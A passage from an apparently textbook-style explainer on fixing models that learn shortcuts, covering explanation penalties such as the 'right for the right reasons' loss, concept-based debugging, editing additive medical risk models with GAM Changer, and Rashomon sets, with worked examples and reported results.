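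The other investigation began because early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or other languages. Anthropic described this in the model's system card, a public report on its testing. In one case, a person wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning, and the model replied in Russian. An SAE feature for Russia was active several words before "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian after researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". A tool that describes activations in words suggested that the model took the message for broken English, probably translated from Russian. In all five conversations that the researchers examined, each with a different language, the model represented the language of its reply long before using it.

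These observations led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that someone had translated foreign prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language. Training on such pairs would teach the model to look for traces of a foreign language in English text and to answer in that language. They later found such pairs in the data. If the original prompts still exist, the analyst can easily repair the pairs by restoring them. Otherwise, the analyst can translate the responses or delete the pairs.

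Anthropic has not documented what it did with the pairs. The system card attributes the behaviour to earlier versions of the model but mentions neither a cause nor a fix. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the pairs as support for their hypothesis and do not describe retraining a model without them. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a shorter account of the work, goes further and refers to "training data that caused this". The match between the predicted fault and the pairs is good evidence for that claim, but only retraining without the pairs could show how much of the behaviour they explain.

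Wrong labels may also explain another failure of Claude Opus 4.6. It repeatedly answered 48 to one mathematics problem, although its written calculations kept giving the correct answer, 24. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the model had memorised training problems with wrong answers. Unlike a patient's unrecorded heart rate, the correct answer to such a problem can be recovered by solving it again.

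## Training a model on the expert's reasons

Changing the data works best when software can replace the shortcut convincingly. If it can't, the analyst can instead add an explanation penalty to the training loss. This term grows when the model relies on parts of the input that the expert has marked irrelevant. For the X-rays, the radiologist only has to outline the sandbag, and nobody has to decide what should replace it. The penalty needs a model with usable gradients, such as a neural network, whereas counterexamples work with any type of model.

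### The "right for the right reasons" loss

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built the penalty from input gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's output is to each pixel. If a model ignores the sandbag, the gradients for all of the sandbag's pixels are zero. Ross and colleagues therefore square these gradients, add them up and include the total in the loss:

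$$L = E + \lambda_1 Q + \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2,$$

where

$$E = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log\hat{y}_{nk} \qquad\text{and}\qquad Q = \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\,\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log\hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2.$$

The first term, $E$, is the usual prediction error, summed over all training examples $n$ and classes $k$. The label $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives class $k$ for that example. $E$ depends only on the probabilities given to the correct classes, and it is zero if the model gives the correct class a probability of 1 for every example.

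The second term contains the explanation penalty, $Q$. Each example consists of many inputs, such as pixels, and $x_{nd}$ is input $d$ of example $n$. The mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the expert has marked that input irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so the model can use unmarked inputs without this penalty. An unannotated example has a mask of zeros and adds nothing to the penalty. The third term, weight decay, penalizes large values of the model's parameters $\theta_i$. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the second and third terms.

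Ross and colleagues could instead have required large gradients in the relevant parts of the image. They decided against this because even a sound model often has small gradients when it is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be.

### A worked example with two features

The earlier linear model, with $x_1$ for the narrowed joint and $x_2$ for the sandbag ($+1$ if present, $-1$ if absent), shows what the penalty does. Let the probability of arthritis be

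$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b)}}.$$

The radiologist has marked $x_2$ irrelevant. There are two classes, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, so the gradient inside the penalty is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_2}\big[\log p + \log(1-p)\big] = (1-p)\,w_2 - p\,w_2 = (1-2p)\,w_2,$$

and the penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda_1$, is $(1-2p)^2\,w_2^2$.

An arthritic dog with both features is at $(1, 1)$. If $b = 0$, weights $(1, 2)$ give it a score of 3 and a $p$ of about 0.95, so the penalty is $(1 - 2p)^2 \times 2^2 \approx 0.82 \times 4 \approx 3.28$. Weights $(3, 0)$ give the same score and probability, but the penalty is zero because $w_2 = 0$. Both models have the same prediction error on this dog. Weight decay favours the wrong model, since $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$ is less than $3^2 + 0^2 = 9$, so only the explanation penalty favours the one that ignores the sandbag.

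The formula can also fail to penalize a model that relies on the sandbag. At $p = 0.5$ the factor $1 - 2p$ is zero, so the penalty is zero whatever the weights are. If the model has weights $(1, 2)$ and $b = -3$, the same dog gets a score of 0 and a probability of 50%, with no penalty, even though removing the sandbag would lower the score to $-4$ and the probability to 2%. The model would still incur a penalty on other dogs, for which its probability is further from 50%. With more than two classes, the penalty is zero when the model gives every class the same probability.

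Using only the predicted class would avoid this blind spot but weaken the penalty where the model is confident. For the dog at $(1, 1)$ with weights $(1, 2)$ and $b = 0$, the penalty would be $(1-p)^2\,w_2^2$, or about 0.009, instead of the 3.28 given by the sum over classes. Ross and colleagues tried both versions and found them comparable, though the sum over classes gave slightly more stable results.

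### Setting the weight of the penalty

Accuracy on held-out data, which analysts usually use to choose a setting such as $\lambda_1$, cannot be used here because the held-out data normally contain the same shortcut, so a model scores better by using it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the prediction error and the penalty term are about equally large. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference. A much larger value makes the prediction error negligible relative to the penalty, and the model ends up guessing at random, which reduces the penalty to zero.

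A good value of $\lambda_1$ for one model is little help in choosing it for another. In the example above, the prediction error is $-\log 0.95 \approx 0.05$, so a $\lambda_1$ of about 0.015 would balance the two terms. Ross and colleagues used 1,000 in most of their experiments, while Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, used 0.001 for the same kind of penalty on images of simple shapes.

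With a suitable weight, the penalty stopped networks from relying on several planted shortcuts. Ross and colleagues' decoy test used handwritten digits instead of fashion products, and the shade of a grey patch revealed the digit only in the training pictures. Without the penalty, their network scored 55% on the test, compared with 96% on ordinary digits. Penalising the patch restored the normal level. In another test, they joined measurements of iris flowers to unrelated measurements of breast tumours, so that either set predicted the label. Removing the flower measurements from the test data lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81% but hardly affected a network trained with the penalty. In both tests, the masks marked the shortcuts perfectly because the team had planted them.

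### Sugar-beet leaves and the agar around them

The sugar-beet study applied the penalty to a shortcut that nobody had deliberately added to the data. Schramowski and colleagues sprayed sugar beets with spores of *Cercospora beticola*, a fungus that causes leaf spot, and later cut discs two centimetres wide from the leaves. They laid the discs on agar and photographed them on five consecutive days with a hyperspectral camera, which records many wavelengths per pixel, including some beyond the visible range. The dataset had 504 images of healthy discs and 1,906 of inoculated ones. To stop the network from recognising individual discs, the team kept all images of each disc together in either the training set or the test set.

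An accuracy of 99% seemed too good for such a difficult task, so the team computed Grad-CAM heat maps and grouped them with a version of spectral relevance analysis. They found that the network used one strategy for each class. It relied on large areas of tissue for healthy leaves and on the agar for inoculated leaves, even when the inoculated tissue had visible spots.

To simulate the interaction with the plant physiologist, the team turned her one rule, that the background is always a wrong reason, into a mask for every image, with 0 on the leaf and 1 everywhere else. They then retrained the network from the same starting values with a modified version of Ross and colleagues' loss. The modified loss penalises gradients at the last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM also uses, instead of at the pixels, and gives the rarer class more weight. The team chose $\lambda_1 = 20$ by looking at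 the resulting heat maps.

They had no images without the shortcut, so they replaced the background in the test images in two ways. One version used the average background value at each wavelength, and the other used the average over whole images, including the leaf. The table gives balanced accuracies:

| Test images | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral, original background | 99% | 95% |
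| Hyperspectral, average background value | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, average of whole images | 50% | 82% |
| Ordinary colour (RGB), original background | 89% | 87%, with some reliance on the background remaining |

The penalty lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points on the original images but raised it by 6 or 32 points when the background was replaced so that the agar no longer indicated the answer. The heat maps moved onto the leaf, and for inoculated leaves they often highlighted the spots that the first network had largely not used. The heat maps alone are weak evidence, because the team had trained the network to produce them and had used them to choose $\lambda_1$. The results with replaced backgrounds are much better evidence because they measure predictions.

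The same results suggest that the correction was incomplete. A network that ignored the background would score 95% on all three sets, but the corrected one fell to 87% and 82% on two of them. This may be because each cell in the last convolutional layer combines information from a patch of the image, so a cell at the edge of the leaf also receives information from the agar. Uniform backgrounds are also unlike anything in the training data, which may itself lower accuracy.

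Schramowski and colleagues could not fully correct the network for ordinary colour images, although they tried values of $\lambda_1$ from 0.1 to 1,000. They think this is because the corrected hyperspectral network mainly used wavelengths that such images do not capture. A penalty can discourage a model from using a wrong reason, but the data must contain enough other evidence for the model to use instead.

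Schramowski and colleagues also penalised the network for using the photographer's source tag in the horse pictures. The heat maps no longer highlighted the tag, and test accuracy over five classes fell from 78% to 73%. Some loss is expected because the tag still marks horses in the test pictures, so the drop doesn't show whether the network improved.

### Requiring attention to the right region

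When experts are confident about the right evidence, the analyst can reward the model for using it. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) did this in *Taking a HINT* for networks that answer questions about photographs. Such networks often answer from the wording of the question alone, for example saying that bananas are "yellow" when those in the picture are green. Earlier researchers had shown volunteers blurred photographs and recorded which areas they sharpened to answer a question, to find out which parts of a picture people need. These records covered about 6% of the data.

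HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning) compares how people and the network rank the regions of a picture. The importance $\alpha_r$ of region $r$ to the network is the gradient of the correct answer's score, added up over the numbers that describe the region. The loss is

$$L_{\text{HINT}} = \sum_{(r',\,r) \in S} |\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r| + \lambda L_{\text{task}},$$

where $S$ contains every pair of regions that the network ranks in the opposite order to people, and $L_{\text{task}}$ is the prediction error. If people rank the joint above the sandbag, but the network gives the sandbag an importance of 2 and the joint 0.5, this pair adds 1.5 to the loss. Using ranks avoids the problem of deciding how large a gradient should be.

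Selvaraju and colleagues tested the network on VQA-CP, a dataset in which the usual answers differ between training and testing. For example, the most common sport might be tennis in training and volleyball in testing. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 46.7%. It did not improve when they instead trained the network's built-in attention scores to match people's, because later layers could still ignore the regions with high scores.

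A year later, a control experiment undermined the obvious interpretation. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with deliberately wrong regions:

| Regions that training favoured | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 84.0% | 40.1% |
| Regions people used | 73.9% | 48.2% |
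| Regions people did not use | 71.2% | 48.0% |
| Random regions | 72.0% | 48.1% |
| None, but with a penalty on every answer for 1% of the data | 78.0% | 48.9% |

Training on the wrong regions helped as much as training on the right ones. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra loss interfered with learning the usual answers, which helps when those answers change at test time. When the usual answers stayed the same, the method lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. The human records had some effect on what the network used, but this did not make it more accurate. Its most influential region was among the three most relevant for about 30% of its correct answers, a higher share than with the wrong regions.

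The experiment suggests a control for any explanation penalty, in which a second model is trained with randomly placed masks of the same size. For the sugar-beet network, this would show how much of the gain came from the physiologist's rule and how much from the disturbance that any penalty causes.

### Several explanations and objectives at once

*Right for Better Reasons* (2021) uses influence functions as explanations instead of input gradients, on the grounds that gradients only approximate the boundary between classes. An analyst can also penalise several types of explanation together, so that training can't minimise the loss by changing one type while another still shows that the model relies on the shortcut.

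A model corrected under one type of explanation may still look faulty under another. Dembinsky and colleagues placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square, a type of background or a tint over the whole image. When they trained networks with constraints on plain gradients, closely related explanations also moved towards the clothing. LIME, SHAP and explanations based on hiding parts of the image moved less, and less consistently.

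Dembinsky and colleagues combined four training objectives, all based on the same type of explanation, an outline of the clothing. One penalises gradients outside the outline, and another matches the gradients to it. A third trains the network on the clothing alone, and the fourth discourages confident predictions when the clothing is removed from the input. The combination improved some results for the coloured square but often lost the benefit of training on the clothing alone, which was the best of the four objectives. In the results reported for the method that the combination came from, using all the objectives together had worked best. Dembinsky and colleagues set the four weights separately rather than searching for the best joint setting, so better tuning might improve the combination.

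In their results, constraints on gradients raised the share of attribution that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. A model can thus satisfy a penalty with little change in its behaviour.

### Penalties along concept directions

Masks are no help when the shortcut and the proper evidence occupy the same pixels. An outline can't separate the size of an ovarian follicle from its cell layers, and a tint covers the whole picture. The analyst can instead find a direction $v$ in the network's activations that represents the unwanted concept, as TCAV does. *Reveal to Revise*, a framework from 2023, and its successors use such directions to correct image classifiers. With $h$ as the part of the network above a chosen layer and $a$ as the activations of an image at that layer, the penalty can take the form

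$$R = \lambda\,\big(\nabla_a h(a) \cdot v\big)^2.$$

This penalty resembles Ross and colleagues', but it applies to a direction inside the network instead of a region of the image. Suppose the sandbag direction is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. If the gradient is $(1, 1)$, its dot product with $v$ is 1.4 and the penalty is $1.96\,\lambda$. If the gradient is $(2, -1.5)$, the dot product is $1.2 - 1.2 = 0$ and there is no penalty. The second gradient is larger, but a small step towards "sandbag" doesn't change the score. The network can still use everything perpendicular to that direction.

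A radiologist sorts some images into those with a sandbag and those without, instead of outlining the sandbag in every image. If sandbags and arthritis tend to occur together in these images, the penalty also teaches the network to ignore the disease. The network may also represent the concept of a sandbag in more than one direction, in which case it can still use the others when one is penalised.

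Most early methods for correcting concepts also changed the loss. Teso and colleagues' 2022 survey lists four methods that debug a model through the concepts behind individual predictions, and all four add a term to the loss.

### Removing concepts and retraining

A concept bottleneck model makes predictions from explicit concepts. Its first part, the concept extractor, scores an image for each of a set of concepts, such as "hooked seabird beak" or "forest". Its second part, usually a linear layer, computes the prediction from these scores alone. An expert can read the list of concepts and reject those that are irrelevant to the task, and the analyst can then set the rejected concepts' weights to zero.

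Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, show that removing concepts from a model is unreliable on its own. The remaining concepts may carry some of the same information, and a model that depended heavily on the removed ones may have learned little else. Ordinary retraining can bring the shortcut back, as it did in a model that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds. After people removed background concepts from that model, retraining added "water" and "bamboo" to its most important concepts.

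Their method, CBDebug, uses the rejected concepts to change the training data before retraining. It has three steps:

1. **Label.** The concept extractor scores every training image for the rejected concepts, so nobody has to annotate the images.
2. **Reweight.** The software makes a second copy of the data in which it shuffles the class labels, which breaks any link between the labels and the rejected concepts. It trains a classifier to tell the copies apart. If $\eta$ is the classifier's probability that an example comes from the shuffled copy, the example gets the weight $u = \eta/(1-\eta)$.
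3. **Augment.** Images with low weights, which fit the shortcut, are the most likely to receive pasted or blended pieces of a rejected concept. Their labels stay the same, as with counterexamples.

The veterinary clinic's data show how the weights work. Of its 100 dogs, 40 are arthritic with a sandbag and 10 are healthy with one. After shuffling, about 25 dogs would fall into each group. An ideal classifier therefore gives the arthritic dogs with sandbags a weight of $25/40 = 0.625$ and the healthy ones $25/10 = 2.5$. Each healthy dog with a sandbag counts four times as much as an arthritic dog with one, the same ratio as balancing by hand. Unlike balancing by hand, shuffling can handle many concepts at once and scores that vary continuously.

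Enouen and Galhotra tested two models. PIP-Net displays its concepts as image patches, and Post-hoc CBM lists them as words. One task was to separate waterbirds from landbirds, with the background as the shortcut. The other was to separate cats from dogs, with indoor or outdoor scenes as the shortcut. The table gives accuracy in the group where each model did worst, such as waterbirds on land:

| Treatment | PIP-Net, birds | PIP-Net, cats and dogs | Post-hoc CBM, birds | Post-hoc CBM, cats and dogs |
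|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Removal only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Removal and reweighting | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Removal alone helped PIP-Net slightly but harmed Post-hoc CBM, probably because Post-hoc CBM used only 10 to 30 concepts and PIP-Net used 100 to 200. CBDebug improved on the original model in all four columns. The size of the gain is uncertain for Post-hoc CBM on birds, where results varied by about 16 percentage points between sessions and reweighting alone did better than CBDebug on average.

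The verdicts came from six sessions with computer science graduate students, who knew about shortcuts but had no special knowledge of birds. Pairs of students who judged the same PIP-Net model agreed on 98% of the bird concepts and 82% of the cat and dog concepts. For concepts expressed in words, agreement was only 51% for birds and 45% for cats and dogs. A patch of forest is plainly not part of a bird, whereas a word such as "striped" could describe either the bird or its surroundings. The students also had to accept or reject each concept for the whole task, not for individual classes.

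The team also used the language model GPT-3.5-turbo to judge the concepts in words. On photographs of skin lesions, the only medical task, CBDebug raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.39 to 0.58. This gain was large, but chance level is 0.5, so the corrected model was still of little use.

### What the experts' reasons cost

*From Attribution to Action* (2025) divides training with explanations into methods that need human annotations, which are costly to collect, and methods that only require a model's explanations and predictions to be consistent. The second kind is cheaper but may settle on regions that mean nothing to a person. Among methods that use human judgements, the amount of work varies widely:

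| Study | What people supplied | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, coloured squares | Masks, produced by a program | About 1,000 images, or 50 if every training batch included some |
| Schramowski and colleagues | One rule about the background | Applied to 2,410 images |
| Selvaraju and colleagues | Records of the regions people needed | 40,554 pairs of an image and a question |
| Enouen and Galhotra | A yes-or-no verdict on each concept | About 10 to 200 concepts per model |
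| Tao and Shokri | A marked region containing the right evidence | Every image, or only those in the rarer class |

Tao and Shokri studied training sets of 10 to 1,500 images. Their method alternates between ordinary training on the labels and a second step in which the network processes each image twice, once whole and once with everything outside the marked region hidden. In this second step, an added layer learns to make the internal features of the whole image resemble those of the marked region. Tao and Shokri consider it a weakness of adding a penalty to the loss that the two goals can pull the same parameters in opposite directions, and separating the steps prevents this.

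Their hardest task was distinguishing two bird species, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, which look alike except for the size of their beaks. With 60 photographs, accuracy was 68% from labels alone and 86% when the training also used marked beaks. After the team planted a coloured square as a shortcut, the accuracies were 70% and 88%, while Ross and colleagues' penalty reached only 73%. The penalty beat training on labels alone in just three of the eight tests with planted shortcuts, a much less encouraging result than those of the original experiments.

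Marking regions only in images of the rarer class also helped. In one experiment, the team trained networks to tell schematic foxes from cats using 100 images, of which 10 showed the rarer class. They then tested the networks on plain triangles and circles, the shapes of the animals' heads. Accuracy was 57% with no regions marked, 64% with regions marked in the 10 rarer-class images, and 66% with regions marked in all 100.

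Tao and Shokri argue that explanations also save money, but their results support this only for small training sets. At the crowd-work prices they quote, a label costs 1.2 cents and a marked region another 3.6 cents. For the foxes and cats, 100 images with labels and regions cost \$4.80 and gave 80% accuracy, compared with \$6 and 75% for 500 images with labels alone. But 500 images with both cost \$24 and gave 87%, compared with \$18 and 88% for 1,500 with labels alone. Explanations are therefore most valuable when more examples are hard to get, as with a rare disease. A specialist's time costs far more than a crowd worker's, and whether explanations save money then depends on how long the specialist takes to outline the evidence after making the diagnosis.

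When the right reasons are unknown, Ross and colleagues suggest asking the expert to choose between trained models. The analyst trains a model, marks the inputs with the largest gradients as irrelevant, trains another model that has to find different evidence, and repeats this until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. On the digits with grey patches, the second model already matched the accuracy of a network trained on ordinary digits, although nobody had marked the patches. Some later models used the patches again, so the expert can't simply choose the last one.

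## Editing a model directly or choosing a different one

Retraining a model to fix one fault can change every part of it, so the analyst has to check for new faults. Some models can instead be edited one part at a time. A generalized additive model (GAM), for example, adds up one curve per variable, so the analyst can redraw part of one curve and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

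The standard argument for such edits comes from a GAM that predicts death from pneumonia, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained on the records of 14,199 patients in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. About 10% of pneumonia patients die, and Caruana (2017) describes the purpose of such predictions as sending low-risk patients home with antibiotics and admitting high-risk patients to hospital. The model gave patients with asthma a lower risk than patients without it, when their actual risk is higher. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) points out that a hospital using the model without inspecting it would have given asthma patients lower priority for a bed.

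The likely reason is that patients with asthma got care sooner, and more of it. Some invented figures show how the model can then be right about the data and dangerous in use. Suppose 10% of patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 5% die after prompt intensive care, but 15% would die if the hospital sent them home. The records contain only the 5%. A model trained on them estimates

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{patient's features, usual care}),$$

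while the admission decision depends on

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{patient's features, sent home}).$$

If the hospital acts on the first number as though it were the second, it withdraws the care that made the number low. Testing the model on held-out patients from the same records would not reveal the mistake, because those patients received the same care.

In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) edited this model with a physician. They set the contribution of asthma to zero, which gives patients with asthma an average risk. With the invented figures, that would raise the prediction from 5% to about 10%, still below 15%. They call the edit conservative and say further experiments must show whether it goes far enough. The records can't show this if hardly anyone with asthma went without the extra care.

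Deleting the asthma column and retraining would be riskier than editing the model, because another variable, such as wheezing, could take over the effect, just as the X-ray room could stand in for the sandbag. An edit prevents this because it leaves the other curves unchanged. But if the wheezing curve already includes part of the asthma effect, that part remains after the edit, so the expert has to inspect the related curves too.

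In the talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare*, Caruana recalled that patterns like this one had earlier kept complex models of pneumonia risk out of use, because nobody could be sure what else such a model had learned.

### A gap in the heart-rate curve

The asthma effect was based on real outcomes, but part of the heart-rate curve that Chen, Tan and colleagues corrected by hand in a pneumonia model was not. The dataset had no heart rates between 38 and 125, because clinicians mostly left normal rates blank and the blanks, which affected 91% of patients, were stored as zero. The model filled this gap with a flat line that adds 0.22 to the risk score.

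Patients coded as zero get a contribution of −0.04, so recording a normal heart rate raises a patient's predicted log-odds of death by 0.26, which multiplies the odds by $e^{0.26} \approx 1.3$. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% when the heart rate is left blank would have a predicted risk of 12.6% with a recorded rate of 75.

This does no harm as long as clinicians keep leaving normal values blank, but it matters once the model is used in a hospital that records every heart rate. Chen, Tan and colleagues expect random forests and neural networks to make much the same error, since most models interpolate between the regions where they have data.

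The best repair would be to recover the true heart rates, but this is rarely possible. Chen, Tan and colleagues instead lowered the curve between 38 and 125 to roughly the level at zero, assuming that the missing heart rates were spread evenly over that range. They expect a similar result from filling in random values from the range and retraining, which relies on the same assumption. However, retraining fits all the curves again and may introduce new problems, while the edit changes only one curve.

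Editing a model cannot fix every bad choice about missing data. In an intensive care dataset, 60% of patients had no P/F ratio, a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen to the blood. Doctors tend not to measure it in patients who look well. Someone had filled the blanks with the average of the recorded values, 323.6, although healthy lungs give a ratio near 1,000. The risk curve therefore dropped sharply at 323, where many fairly healthy patients shared a value with a few who were really ill. No single risk value at that point is right for both groups, so the analyst has to return to the data, give the blanks their own code and retrain the model.

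Two more elaborate methods, which estimate each missing value from a patient's other measurements, did not help here. They also produced ratios well below 1,000, and they spread the healthy patients over a wider stretch of the curve, which lowered the predicted risk of many patients with poor lungs. Chen, Tan and colleagues wrote a program to detect suspicious spikes at a variable's average, and it flagged 4 of the 13 continuous variables in this dataset.

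### Editing curves with GAM Changer

Editing a GAM used to require writing code to change individual weights. Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer so that a physician could edit one with a mouse. After selecting part of a curve, the user can drag it up or down, draw a straight line through it, flatten it to the height of its left or right end, set it to zero, or force it to only rise or only fall.

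The last tool makes the smallest change that removes the wrong turns. The software stores a curve as a series of bins, each with a score $s_k$ and a number of patients $n_k$. To make the curve rise, it looks for new scores $s'_k$ that solve

$$\min_{s'} \sum_k n_k\,(s'_k - s_k)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad s'_1 \le s'_2 \le s'_3 \le \dots$$

Suppose three neighbouring bins have scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and contain 100, 10 and 30 patients. The second and third scores are in the wrong order, so the tool replaces both with their average, weighted by patient numbers, $(10 \times 0.5 + 30 \times 0.3)/40 = 0.35$, and leaves the first at 0.2. A straight line between the first and third scores would ignore the patient numbers and set the middle score to 0.25.

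While the user edits, the program recalculates accuracy and other measures for all patients in a sample, those in the selected part of the curve, or a subgroup such as women. It also lists the variables whose distributions differ most between the affected patients and the whole dataset. The program records each edit with a time and a comment, and the user can return to any earlier version. The user must confirm each edit before saving the model.

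A physician on the team used the program on a model of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, trained on 26,564 children at a large hospital. The model used seven continuous measurements and 83 keywords from the description of the child's complaint, and its area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.865. The physician edited it during a video call with three other researchers:

| Variable | Pattern in the curve | Edit | Reason |
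|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | A peak in risk near 96°F | Straight line from 95 to 96.5°F | 96°F is no more dangerous than 95°F |
| Temperature | A dip from 103 to 104°F | Levelled | Doctors may delay treatment to see whether fever medicine works |
| Temperature | Small dips from 104 to 105.5°F | Forced to rise steadily | A child in a dip could miss treatment |
| Breathing rate | Falling risk at more than 21 breaths a minute below normal | Levelled | No physiological explanation |
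| Breathing rate | Fluctuations from 7 to 40 breaths above normal | Forced to rise steadily | Faster breathing should not lower the risk |
| Systolic blood pressure | Falling risk at more than 15 points below normal | Raised to the level at −15 | Low pressure is a warning sign, and a false alarm is safer than a missed case |

Some edits required clinical judgment as well as the rule that curves should be smooth. Many children with high breathing rates have asthma or bronchiolitis and don't need treatment for sepsis, so the physician wanted to keep a plateau in that range that a straight line would have erased. The physician also kept a sudden rise at very high blood pressures. The readings there were probably errors, but extra false alarms seemed acceptable. Wang and colleagues say they would edit differently for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

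The label in this dataset records whether a child was treated for sepsis, so the model partly learned when doctors treat for it. The physician's explanation of the dip at 103°F is a version of the asthma problem.

Wang and colleagues do not report the sepsis model's accuracy after the edits. For the pneumonia model, they report the effect of one edit, to the predicted risk for patients over 100, which had been about the same as for people 30 years younger. Raising it to match the risk for slightly younger patients lowered accuracy by 0.0004 on a sample of 5,000. The edit affected 28 patients, disproportionately women, and the model misclassified two more of them, both survivors it now predicted would die. Almost any edit affecting so few patients, harmful or helpful, would barely change overall accuracy, and the sample came from the training data.

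The 2022 paper reports that a large hospital will adapt the edited sepsis model and describes plans for a long-term study there, but it reports no use with patients. The case for the edits therefore rests on the physician's reasoning.

Seven data scientists who built GAMs at work also tried the program for about an hour each on a model of loan repayment. They rated it 6.1 out of 7 for ease of use, and all seven gave it the top score for enjoyment. Wang and colleagues had recruited them through the website of a GAM library, so they were probably well disposed toward the program. Their accounts of their own work are more informative than the ratings. All had seen curves that made no sense, and most already fixed them by dropping variables, changing settings or smoothing the curves automatically. Two had to fix them because US lenders must be able to explain a refusal to the applicant.

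Participants disagreed on what counts as a fault. In the loan model, the predicted chance of repayment rose as an applicant's debts went from 0% to 3% of income. Five participants found this plausible, since people without debts may have little experience of repaying them. Two of the five levelled the curve anyway, one to keep the relationship simple and the other to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another would not change it without asking a finance expert, and a fourth kept the trend but smoothed out small bumps. One participant considered retraining more objective than any manual edit. The program recorded each change, but these records could not show which participants were right.

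### Choosing among models that are nearly as good

An edit may also make the model worse in ways the expert did not intend. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, point out that GAM Changer gives no guarantee that the edited model still performs well. Their alternative is to compute a whole collection of good models and let the expert choose one. Such a collection is known as a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For a dataset $D$ and a limit $\theta$, it contains every setting $\omega$ of the model's weights whose loss stays within the limit:

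$$R(\theta, D) = \{\, \omega : L(\omega; D) \le \theta \,\}.$$

In most of their experiments, $\theta$ was 1% above the lowest loss that any model of this kind achieved. The loss included penalties for large weights and for curves with many steps.

GAM classifiers have no exact formula for this set, so Zhong and colleagues approximate it with an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an ellipse. The arthritis model with weights $w_1$ for the narrowed joint and $w_2$ for the sandbag needs only two dimensions. Suppose the best model has weights $(1, 1)$ and the good models are those with

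$$4\,(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}(w_1 - w_2)^2 \le 1.$$

The first term tightly limits changes to the total weight, which matters a great deal because the joint and the sandbag usually occur together. The second allows larger changes to the split between them, which hardly matters. If the analyst deletes the sandbag's weight, the result is $(1, 0)$, for which the left side is 4.25. This model is outside the set because the joint's weight is only half the original total. The nearest good model is about $(1.24, 0.32)$, which restores a third of the sandbag's influence. But if the expert insists that $w_2$ be exactly zero, the search finds a good model at about $(1.88, 0)$.

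Zhong and colleagues demonstrate both kinds of request on a diabetes model whose curve for blood pressure had a small upward jump at about 60. When they required the curve to fall steadily, the software found a model in the set that met this requirement. When they instead drew the curve they wanted, no model in the set matched it, and the closest good model still had a small jump. Each search took less than a tenth of a second.

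The set can also show whether a pattern deserves an expert's attention. In the intensive-care data, one model had a deep dip at a P/F ratio of about 330. Of 10,000 models drawn from the set, 7,012 had a downward jump there, and some of the others jumped upwards. Only about 0.01% of patients fell in that bin, so the curve could take almost any height there without affecting the loss. The software can also find the good model that relies least on a suspected shortcut. Glucose remained important even in the diabetes model that used it least.

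Computing the ellipsoid for a fixed division of the variables into bins took between 5 and 18 minutes. Ellipsoids for coarser divisions can then be derived from it in under a thousandth of a second each, but the number of coarser divisions grows quickly, with 184,756 ways to choose 10 of 20 possible merges. The approximation also becomes inaccurate if the analyst merges too many bins. Zhong and colleagues leave open how a person could explore so many models.

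A more basic limit is that models qualify for the set by their loss on the flawed data. No patient in the data has a heart rate between 38 and 125, so lowering the curve there doesn't change the loss, and the repaired model stays in the set. But asthma did predict survival in the records, so removing its effect raises the loss. If the loss rises too far, the safer model drops out of the set. Software that then returns the nearest qualifying model would restore some of the danger the physician had removed. An expert who knows that the data are misleading should be prepared to choose a model outside the set.

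### Rules laid over a model and rules built into it

GAM editing works only on GAMs, but the method in *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021) works with any type of model. It leaves the model unchanged and applies the expert's corrections on top. In the paper's example, a bank used to approve loans for people over 30 with a master's degree and an income above 50,000, and now lowers the age limit to 26. A model trained on the old decisions may still reject a 28-year-old who meets the other two conditions.

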